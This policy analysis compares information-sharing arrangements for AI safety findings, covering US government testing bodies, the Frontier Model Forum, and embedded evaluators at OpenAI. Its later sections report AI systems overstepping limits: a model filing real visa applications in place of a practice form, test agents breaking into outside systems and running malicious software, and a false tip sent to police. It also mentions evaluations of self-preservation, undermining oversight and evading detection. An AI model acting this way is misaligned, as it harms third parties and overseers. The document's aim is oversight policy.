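The Act would cover only some of what AI evaluators find. It does not specifically mention AI, though the House bill would add a definition of it. A report that hackers are using a flaw in a model to break into company networks probably qualifies as cyber threat information, but a finding that a model can help a novice make a toxin almost certainly does not.

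### Why members use some bodies and neglect others

| | ASIAS | Nuclear institute | Automated Indicator Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Agreements bar punitive use of the data | Reports are confidential | The 2015 Act limits lawsuits and antitrust claims |
| Return for members | Comparison with the industry average | Expert advice, better grades and cheaper insurance | Indicators, many also available elsewhere |
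| Sanction | None | Higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives | None |
| Who holds the information | A non-profit that does not regulate | A body that the industry owns | A federal agency |
| Participation | Over 99 per cent of airline operations | Every US operator | 105 participants, down from 304 |

Legal protection is not enough to keep companies sharing. Automated Indicator Sharing lost two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024, although the 2015 Act was in force throughout. The Justice Department told the IC OIG that some companies still feared antitrust trouble, even though the Act exempts the sharing it covers from antitrust law. Protection may still be necessary, since the airlines would not contribute until they had it. Comparing how much companies shared just before and during the Act's 2025 lapse would help test whether it is.

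The benefit of contributing seems to matter more. An airline's benchmark is useful only if most other airlines also send data, and the airline can't easily get a similar one elsewhere. A company connected to Automated Indicator Sharing receives everyone's indicators whether or not it sends any, so it can easily leave the work to others. For AI developers, a benefit comparable to the airline benchmark might be a private report comparing their safeguards with their rivals', available only to companies that submit their own results.

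ASIAS has no sanctions but covers almost all airline flights, so a body doesn't always need sanctions to get information. The nuclear institute uses its sanctions for something harder, making badly run companies change. An AI body that only collected reports could perhaps do without sanctions if its members got enough in return, but one that wanted a developer to fix a dangerous model would need the backing of an insurer or regulator.

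The effect of trust in the body that holds the information is hard to separate from the effects of other features, because there are only three cases and the bodies differ in several ways. Neglect also explains part of the federal system's decline, since an agency that stops advertising a service will lose users however well designed the service is. But trust may still matter, because the Justice Department reported that some companies expect cooperation with law enforcement to bring regulatory trouble, and neither MITRE nor the nuclear institute is a law enforcement agency.

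A sharing body for AI developers could not earn trust the way ASIAS does, because there are too few developers. When 46 airlines share an average, each can subtract its own figure and learn only the average of the other 45. If two AI companies shared an average, each could work out the other's exact result, and if three did, any two could combine their figures to work out the third's. Removing names would not help much, because an experienced tester can often recognise a model from its answers. The nuclear institute is a better precedent, since its reviewers know which plant they are grading and the members rely on them to keep the findings confidential.

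## How the US government has coordinated AI testing

The US government has been building coordinating bodies for AI testing since November 2024, when several agencies agreed to test models together. By November 2026 it had added a classified testing programme, plans for a clearing house for software flaws, a task force that reports to the President and another inside the Justice Department. These bodies deal with AI directly, so evidence from them doesn't depend on imperfect comparisons between AI companies and spies or airlines. But their record is short, and the government keeps much of it secret.

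### TRAINS and the agreements with developers

Testing a model for a dangerous capability takes people who know how to question it and people who can tell whether its answers would work. In the US government, these people mostly work for different agencies. The TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) brings them together. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, lists the founding members in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part.

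CAISSI chairs the taskforce. The other members lend specialists and technical facilities, help develop test methods, and join in risk assessments and "red-teaming", in which testers act as attackers. For example, if CAISSI wants to know whether a model could help someone build a radiological weapon, it can get the model from the developer, and a physicist from an Energy Department laboratory can write the questions and mark the answers. Because the two agencies combine their knowledge during the test, rather than exchanging only finished reports as the CIA and the FBI often did, each is less likely to misread the result.

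TRAINS convenes its members but does not direct them, so it depends on their willingness to cooperate. The founding announcement gives CAISSI no power to order another agency to join a test or share what it knows.

CAISI gets models to test through voluntary agreements with developers. Under the first two, Anthropic and OpenAI let it test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every leading company. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI can test these three companies' models in classified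 environments and study versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

Both terms make the tests more informative. A model that refuses questions about nerve agents may still be able to answer them in detail, and a tester who sees only the refusals could wrongly conclude that it can't. In a classified setting, an official can ask questions that contain secrets, such as a detail of weapon design, without exposing those secrets on a company's ordinary computers.

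The stated total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how many other TRAINS members joined, what the testers found or what developers did with the results. Two of CAISI's public assessments cover Chinese models. One found that DeepSeek's model underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. The other covered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. CAISI risks little by publishing a Chinese model's weaknesses, but an American company could stop cooperating if CAISI embarrassed it. The published assessments are therefore a poor guide to what CAISI has found in the models it tests by agreement.

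### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump nearly signed an order on AI testing in late May 2026, and the White House had already invited technology executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the signing after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want the United States to lose its lead over China because of a regulatory "blocker". On 2 June he signed a similar text as Executive Order 14409.

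An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but the final order allows 30. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes Sacks calling the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a release. He also said the review would apply only to models that mark a clear advance in hacking ability, not to every new version.

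The order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) sets up the review in three steps. First, agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and set a threshold. Second, the director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". Third, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive it early.

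Thirty days is several times longer than the week or less that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, and a developer does not have to wait for that decision. The order also expressly rules out any licence or permit for releasing a model. An agency that discovered a serious danger during the 30 days would have to persuade the developer to hold back the model or find a power in another law.

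The review's threshold also measures only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. TRAINS and CAISI's agreements would still allow agencies to test for biological danger, but no official is responsible for deciding which models pose enough biological risk to need a closer look.

When agencies disagree about whether a model is covered, the NSA's director decides after consulting officials from the White House, CISA and the Defense Department. The order doesn't list the Commerce Department among those to consult, although CAISI belongs to it. Commerce has a say only in how the programme works. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments share the task of designing the programme but have no rule for settling disputes between them, so a serious disagreement would probably go to the White House.

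Giving the decision to one person avoids what happened before the Flight 253 attack, when no agency thought it was in charge. The disadvantage is that a mistake in the benchmark or by the judge can go uncorrected. If the benchmark omits a type of attack, a model that excels at it could fall below the threshold, and there would be no second decision. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including cyber risks, so its work overlaps with the NSA's. CAISSI could supply an independent check if it used different tests and the NSA were willing to reopen a decision because of them.

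The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that finds unknown flaws is both useful and dangerous to it. A Semafor columnist sees early access in much the same way, as a head start for the government in both attack and defence. The NSA therefore has a good reason to test models carefully, but also a reason to keep some of what it learns secret.

Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and access to a model comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. In the earlier example, companies A and B have a fault in common. If the NSA found it in A's model, it could tell A, but it would have no duty to warn B, and its confidentiality terms with A might prevent it from doing so.

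The order's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse would not clearly solve this problem either. It is meant to repair ordinary software, now that AI models can find flaws in it quickly. The Treasury Department leads it, and AI companies and operators of services such as power grids take part voluntarily. They would divide up the scanning so they don't get in each other's way, check that suspected flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs. The order does not mention tricks that defeat a model's safeguards, which are a different kind of flaw.

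### What agencies have put into practice

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July and the benchmark and review programme by 1 August. It is unclear whether the Treasury met its deadline. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the department had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the coming budget year, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and threats could attract attackers. Companies lobbied to renew the 2015 cyber-sharing law, which suggests that they expected to use the clearinghouse but does not show that it had fixed anything.

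The review programme seems to have made more progress. In August the White House said it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details. Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). That goes well beyond the few advanced models Sacks described, and would be hard to achieve through a voluntary programme.

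Safety advocates criticised the secrecy, and the Semafor columnist conceded that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. He still thought the government had little to hide, because the science of testing AI is where aviation was in the 1920s. That may be true of the methods, but it does not justify hiding how the programme is run. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it could publish the number of models submitted, the average time testers had, and how often testing led a developer to change something. These figures would not help an attacker much, and they would let outsiders see whether the programme was active.

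### Strain at CAISSI

CAISSI already had seventeen tasks under the President's AI Action Plan before the order, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* from December 2025. They ranged from security research and voluntary standards to the state of global competition in AI. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI is allocated $10 million a year, which is less than the federal system for sharing cyber threat indicators costs. The government spends more than this on testing AI, because other agencies lend people and laboratories through TRAINS, but CAISSI relies on those agencies for work it can't afford to do alone.

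CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, apparently Chris Fall, who was director when the Commerce Department announced the May agreements, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. This turnover happened while the government was redesigning how it tests AI, when a permanent director could have argued for a larger role.

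CAISSI has stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, but it has not stopped publishing altogether. It was one of three agencies that issued guidance on AI incidents in October, and its website still displayed the GLM-5.2 assessment in November. The reason the reports stopped is not public. More classified testing or promises to developers could have left less to publish, but the cause could also be a political decision.

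In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argues more broadly that treating model safety as a matter of national security lets the executive make decisions in secret and draws attention away from privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Others think being closer to the President could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a stronger centre would also have made the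 director a principal adviser to the President, so direct access is not necessarily a flaw.

The Federation's plan, however, would have made the relationship formal, funded it accordingly, and had government auditors review it after three years. An informal arrangement offers less standing, since CAISI had neither a permanent director nor more money when the report appeared. It also makes interference harder to detect, because Congress cannot easily ask who changed a finding if nobody recorded who was entitled to see it. The evidence so far makes a loss of independence the more plausible reading. A larger budget and a return to publishing evaluation reports would be good reasons to reconsider.

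### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Five days later he announced a task force with the new term in its name, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

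The head of AI policy thus comes from the DNI's office, which had recently lost much of its staff. As DNI, Clayton has some legal authority over the NSA, which he shares with the Defense Department. He has no authority over CAISSI, the Treasury or AI companies, so he needs the President's backing when dealing with them. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which has the most experience testing models with their developers.

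The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It set up three committees: one on reporting and response under Michael, one on critical infrastructure under Kupor, and one on law enforcement under Ferguson. It also decided to commission a study of AI risks from the President's science and technology advisers. Clayton said Sacks would lead a risk study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks had campaigned against the May draft of the executive order, so readers will have reason to check whether the study treats the case for stronger oversight fairly.

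Incident reporting became an early priority because of a mistake by an Anthropic model. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October.

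The Force's leaders responded that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael's committee is to design a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and defeated safeguards. The charter proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* notes that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton says that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. These agencies can punish a company that breaks an existing law, but reporting late is an offence only if a law sets a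 deadline.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The White House's account of the first meeting supports her, because it says the group was established for only 120 days. Counting from 15 October, that period ends on 12 February 2027, when the Force's recommendations are due, so it is too early to judge them. But a reporting system will need someone to run it after February, and the government left the Information Sharing Environment without a programme manager for years after its founders had turned their attention elsewhere.

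The day after the Force first met, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The last three are to coordinate with the organisations affected, notify the government and inform the public. CAISSI wrote the document with units of the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, and the agencies gave developers one set of advice instead of three. That is a modest success for coordination, though they must have written most of it before that meeting.

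The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's policies or security. The definition excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga objects to this exclusion and to the guidance being for organisations that train, test or deploy such agents, not those whose systems the agents break into. His firm has a commercial interest in the subject, but the second objection is sound. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its own test was responsible, so a reporting system that took reports only from developers would have started five days late.

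The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. It will organise the department's AI investigations, keep its offices from interfering with each other's work and act as its contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). An AI developer in the United States could now have to deal with five groups.

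| Group | Who leads it | What it coordinates | Hold over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS | CAISSI | Joint tests for national security risks | Voluntary agreements |
| Classified cyber review | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Tests of hacking ability before release | Voluntary |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | Finding and repairing software flaws | Voluntary |
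| Super Intelligence Force | The DNI | AI policy and incident reporting | None of its own |
| Justice Department task force | Two senior department officials | Investigations and lawsuits | Existing criminal and civil law |

Each group has a distinct purpose, but a developer with an urgent problem may not know whom to call. CAISI is officially industry's "primary point of contact" for testing, but if a model under test broke into a hospital's network, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and Michael's committee would all have reason to want to be told first. The Force could remove much of this confusion by creating a single clearing house for reports and a rule about who must pass them on. The clearing house would need a small staff but no power to direct anyone.

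### What the public evidence shows

The agreements improve information sharing by giving government testers access to some unreleased models from five developers, which the testers could not have obtained on their own. What the agencies then tell each other is unknown. Each company can also leave its agreement, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join the cyber review.

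Timing looks better for planned tests than for accidents, since the review can begin a month before the first outsiders receive a model. The Mitiga executive says that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia after its agents breached a government system there, and that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A legal duty to report could shorten the first kind of delay but not the second, because companies can't report incidents they haven't detected.

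Joint testing should help officials understand results, since the specialists see a model's answers for themselves, but it cannot make up for weak methods. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake made along the way. If every agency in TRAINS used the same incomplete check, their agreement would not show that the agent had acted safely.

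In at least one case, the administration required a company, Anthropic, to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, which shows that officials have some power over releases that the order does not provide. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this action with the order's voluntary approach. The suspension is evidence for coordination only if a joint test prompted it, and it is unclear from the public record whether one did.

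Outsiders cannot judge whether any of these decisions avoided harm. Secrecy also keeps them from knowing simpler facts, such as whether the NSA's findings reach CAISI and whether developers fix the problems testers find. Auditors with security clearances could check such facts without publishing any test questions. In 2017, three inspectors general carried out a similar review of a system for terrorism information and publicly reported problems in it while keeping its contents secret.

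## What AI companies and independent evaluators share in practice

US government testing is voluntary and doesn't give developers a right to learn what testers found in a rival's model. Companies and independent evaluators have therefore made private arrangements to share information, and most of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from the parties themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum

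The Frontier Model Forum, which launched in July 2023, has the most formal information-sharing arrangement among developers. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in March 2025 all of them signed a voluntary agreement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as narrow in scope. It covers weaknesses in models, such as tricks that defeat safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

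The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and planning for incidents, and all nine concern safety or security. A company that heard about a new hacking ability in a rival's model could test its own models for the same ability, but could not use the news to plan a competing product. News about capabilities is the most likely to cause trouble under competition law, but the members' lawyers found a way to include it. Some legal doubt remained, and more than a year after the signing, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, was still asking Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of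 Chris Meserole*).

It is hard to tell how much the members use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had shared security weaknesses, collections of techniques for bypassing safeguards, and safety procedures. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It didn't say how many reports were shared or give an example of a fix, so outsiders can't check the claim or judge its importance. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

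Independent evaluators are not parties to the agreement. In the earlier example, an evaluator finds a fault in company A's model that company B's model probably shares. The fault fits the Forum's first category, so A could report it to B through the Forum if both are members. A is not required to do so, and the evaluator cannot report it through the Forum. The six members do not include SpaceXAI, which signed the White House accord in September 2026, or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers and is exploring what it could share with governments.

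Meserole advised Congress to strengthen channels like his instead of creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster than setting up an institution. He has an obvious interest in recommending this, but he is probably right about speed. His warning that important signals can get lost in a growing volume of information is also consistent with the experience of the federal cyber threat system.

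The Forum also wants near misses and other minor incidents left to voluntary channels, and doesn't want participation in those channels to trigger a legal duty to report. The airlines' experience supports this, since they shared their data only after agreeing that nobody would use it to punish them. But voluntary channels let companies decide which near misses others hear about. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, spoke in support of SAFE, a proposed confidential exchange for such reports. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that tested a boundary and failed.

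### Rivals testing each other's models

In early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published their findings on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm, and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. The tests were simulations, with some of the safeguards around the models switched off.

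Such an exchange is useful mainly because each company runs its own tests on the other's model. If a company trains a model and also designs its tests, the same blind spot can affect both. A rival is less likely to share the blind spot and has no reason to be lenient. It may have a reason to be harsh, but when both companies publish at the same time, each knows the other could be just as harsh.

The tests came too late to affect the decision to release the models, which were already on sale. By the time the results were published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and was already replacing the tested models. OpenAI (2025) said GPT-5 was substantially better on some of the problems the tests covered.

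In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding version of their 2025 exercise, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, which relayed a report by The Information. Each company would query the other's commercial models as a paying customer does, and neither would keep data from the tests. The ban on keeping data would make it harder for one company to train on the other's answers, but it might also prevent testers from revisiting old results when a new danger appears. Like the 2025 exercise, the proposed deal covers only models already on the market and would not show how either company uses its models internally.

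### Evaluators inside OpenAI

To answer some questions, evaluators need access that no customer has. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR information about incidents involving its own internal use of AI models. METR (2026) welcomed this but noted that if later models misbehaved less often, they might be safer or they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that a test before release could not determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, is meant to get that access.

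OpenAI tried the arrangement on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and the devices they used never left the building, CNA reports. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, although they could in some previous evaluations. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every fault affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

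The summary appeared on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended. Until then, a rival with similar safeguards had no general account of the work unless OpenAI gave it one privately. It would be unfair to treat these terms as a settled model, because the exercise was mainly a trial of the access itself, and METR and Redwood expect more openness in future.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, would help monitor training. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and had preliminarily agreed to also assess the monitoring system. Transluce would examine whether OpenAI's own safety evaluations after training were good enough. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with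 four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord.

Apollo's terms are the best known. It will have six researchers inside OpenAI for four months, about seventeen times the working time of the summer pilot if all six work full time. They can examine relevant code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

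*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo on what it may publish. Apollo will write two reports with its own conclusions, methods and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. This is an improvement on the summer pilot because readers will at least know that something is missing and why it matters.

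A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone OpenAI has not chosen approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

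This rule keeps Apollo from publishing office gossip as fact, but it also lets the company see which questions are close to uncovering something. In 2001 the CIA analyst "Dave" knew about Mihdhar's visa but did not mention it at a meeting with FBI agents because nobody asked him. An evaluator who can only question approved employees about agreed subjects could miss a fact in the same way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She adds that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

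In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. Von Arx and other critics compare the programme with that promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms, since an employee doing comparable work would not need permission to talk to a colleague.

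The other agreements differ in their main audience. Goodfire will publish some findings but works mostly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and such work could make a model safer without telling people outside OpenAI much. METR can decide what to look for within the chosen training run. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether a model is ready for release. The study could provide evidence on whether a finding changed a decision, which is missing almost everywhere else.

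It is unclear whether any of the four may take what they learned at OpenAI to another company. Any developer can read a published conclusion, so in the example B could learn of A's fault from an evaluator's report. But A could have the evidence removed before publication, and B might need it to reproduce the fault. What evaluators remember is harder to control. An evaluator who has seen a safeguard fail at one company will naturally check for the same failure at the next, even after leaving their laptop on the first company's premises. An agreement could allow this but forbid the evaluator to reveal whose safeguard failed.

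METR has already pooled material from several developers without a central body. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on models and information that the developers shared, along with public sources, to assess the danger from AI agents working inside AI companies. This approach requires each company to trust the same evaluator, and the companies still decide what to contribute.

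### The evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators have tried to agree on terms before individual companies set them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published on 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions.

Evaluators should be independent: the company should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. A company should use several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. They should be protected from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should have the same access as the senior employees who assess comparable risks, except to the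 sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

| Subject | Evaluator Forum's condition | Summer pilot at OpenAI | Apollo's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Findings and evidence | A broad summary of the full report | Two reports with Apollo's conclusions |
| Redaction | For a limited time and listed reasons | OpenAI could redact, and evaluators could not disclose it on their own | OpenAI may ask for it, and Apollo may explain its effect |
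| Systems | The same access as senior risk staff | Internal code and documents | Agreed models, periods and questions |
| Staff | Candid private conversations | Some technical staff | People whom OpenAI approves |

The Forum cannot enforce these conditions, though it says evaluators have begun to adopt a more detailed standard called AEF-1. A shared minimum can still help evaluators bargain. If each negotiates alone, a company can choose whoever accepts the least access, much as Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared that developers would choose the least demanding certifier. If the best evaluators refuse anything below a common minimum, the company has to offer more or explain why it is using someone else. The November agreements suggest that this pressure on companies is weak so far. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, and Charles Foster of METR's policy staff both signed the letter in a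 personal capacity. Two months later, both organisations joined a programme in which no evaluator could read internal messages.

Some signatories run organisations that would gain work and influence if companies met the conditions, so the conditions are worth checking against practice elsewhere. Most look ordinary by the standards of financial auditing. Equal access would burden companies most, because they have to protect trade secrets from evaluators as well as from theft. Even if companies met every condition, B might not hear about A's fault in time, because none of the conditions requires an evaluator to warn other developers. B would usually have to wait for a public report.

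### Secrets and three dismissals

CNA reports that AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable because the evaluators most useful to a company have often worked with its competitors. METR is one of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has named it as an organisation that could check his company's safety commitments. METR's researchers could therefore learn sensitive facts about both companies.

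On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and on making models act as intended. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports an accusation that material had gone to an outside safety organisation, but neither the material nor the organisation has been identified. Korbak had said publicly that he was the technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, but the newspaper did not connect the dismissals to that work.

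The three fired researchers responded with an open letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees. They accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety and feared that its handling of the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly (ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026)). They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns around OpenAI's latest model (Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026)). They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in.

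Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's 9 October response, which says the investigation uncovered a breach beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

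Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without knowing what the employees shared, with whom and under what rules. If they gave a rival's contractor the design of an unreleased model, most companies would have dismissed them. If they gave an evaluator context it needed for an agreed investigation, the dismissals look much harsher. In either case, a cautious employee could conclude that it is safer to tell an evaluator too little than too much. The 9/11 Commission found the same imbalance in the intelligence agencies. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce the fear of saying too much. The list of approved employees in Apollo's agreement partly does this, but employees who aren't on it still have good reason to stay silent.

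### The test incidents of 2026

The break-ins of spring 2026, when models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got out of Irregular's faulty test environment, show how these private channels worked when something went wrong. Constantin dates the tests to May, but Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced its incidents back to April. Either some of those incidents happened in other tests or the problem began before May.

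| Developer | When its models entered outside systems | When it knew | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | May | Late July | 4 August |
| Meta | May | Late July | Before Google |
| Google | May | Late July | Probably mid-September |

Google disclosed last, on an estimated date of around 17 September, assuming Anthropic disclosed first, seven weeks earlier. Google had already told the affected companies and the authorities. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* recounts Anthropic's disclosure that its models had accessed systems at three organisations, including a working database, and that a malicious software package created by one of the models had run on 15 real systems. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found its models going beyond the intended limits of a test.

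All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed its sharing agreement more than a year earlier. They may have warned each other privately in late July, but no one has said so publicly. The agreement also did not clearly cover the incidents. The models' behaviour arguably showed a dangerous capability, but the shared cause was a fault in a contractor's test environment, which is neither a weakness in a model nor an attack on one. Irregular was best placed to see that the four cases were connected, but it was not a member of the Forum.

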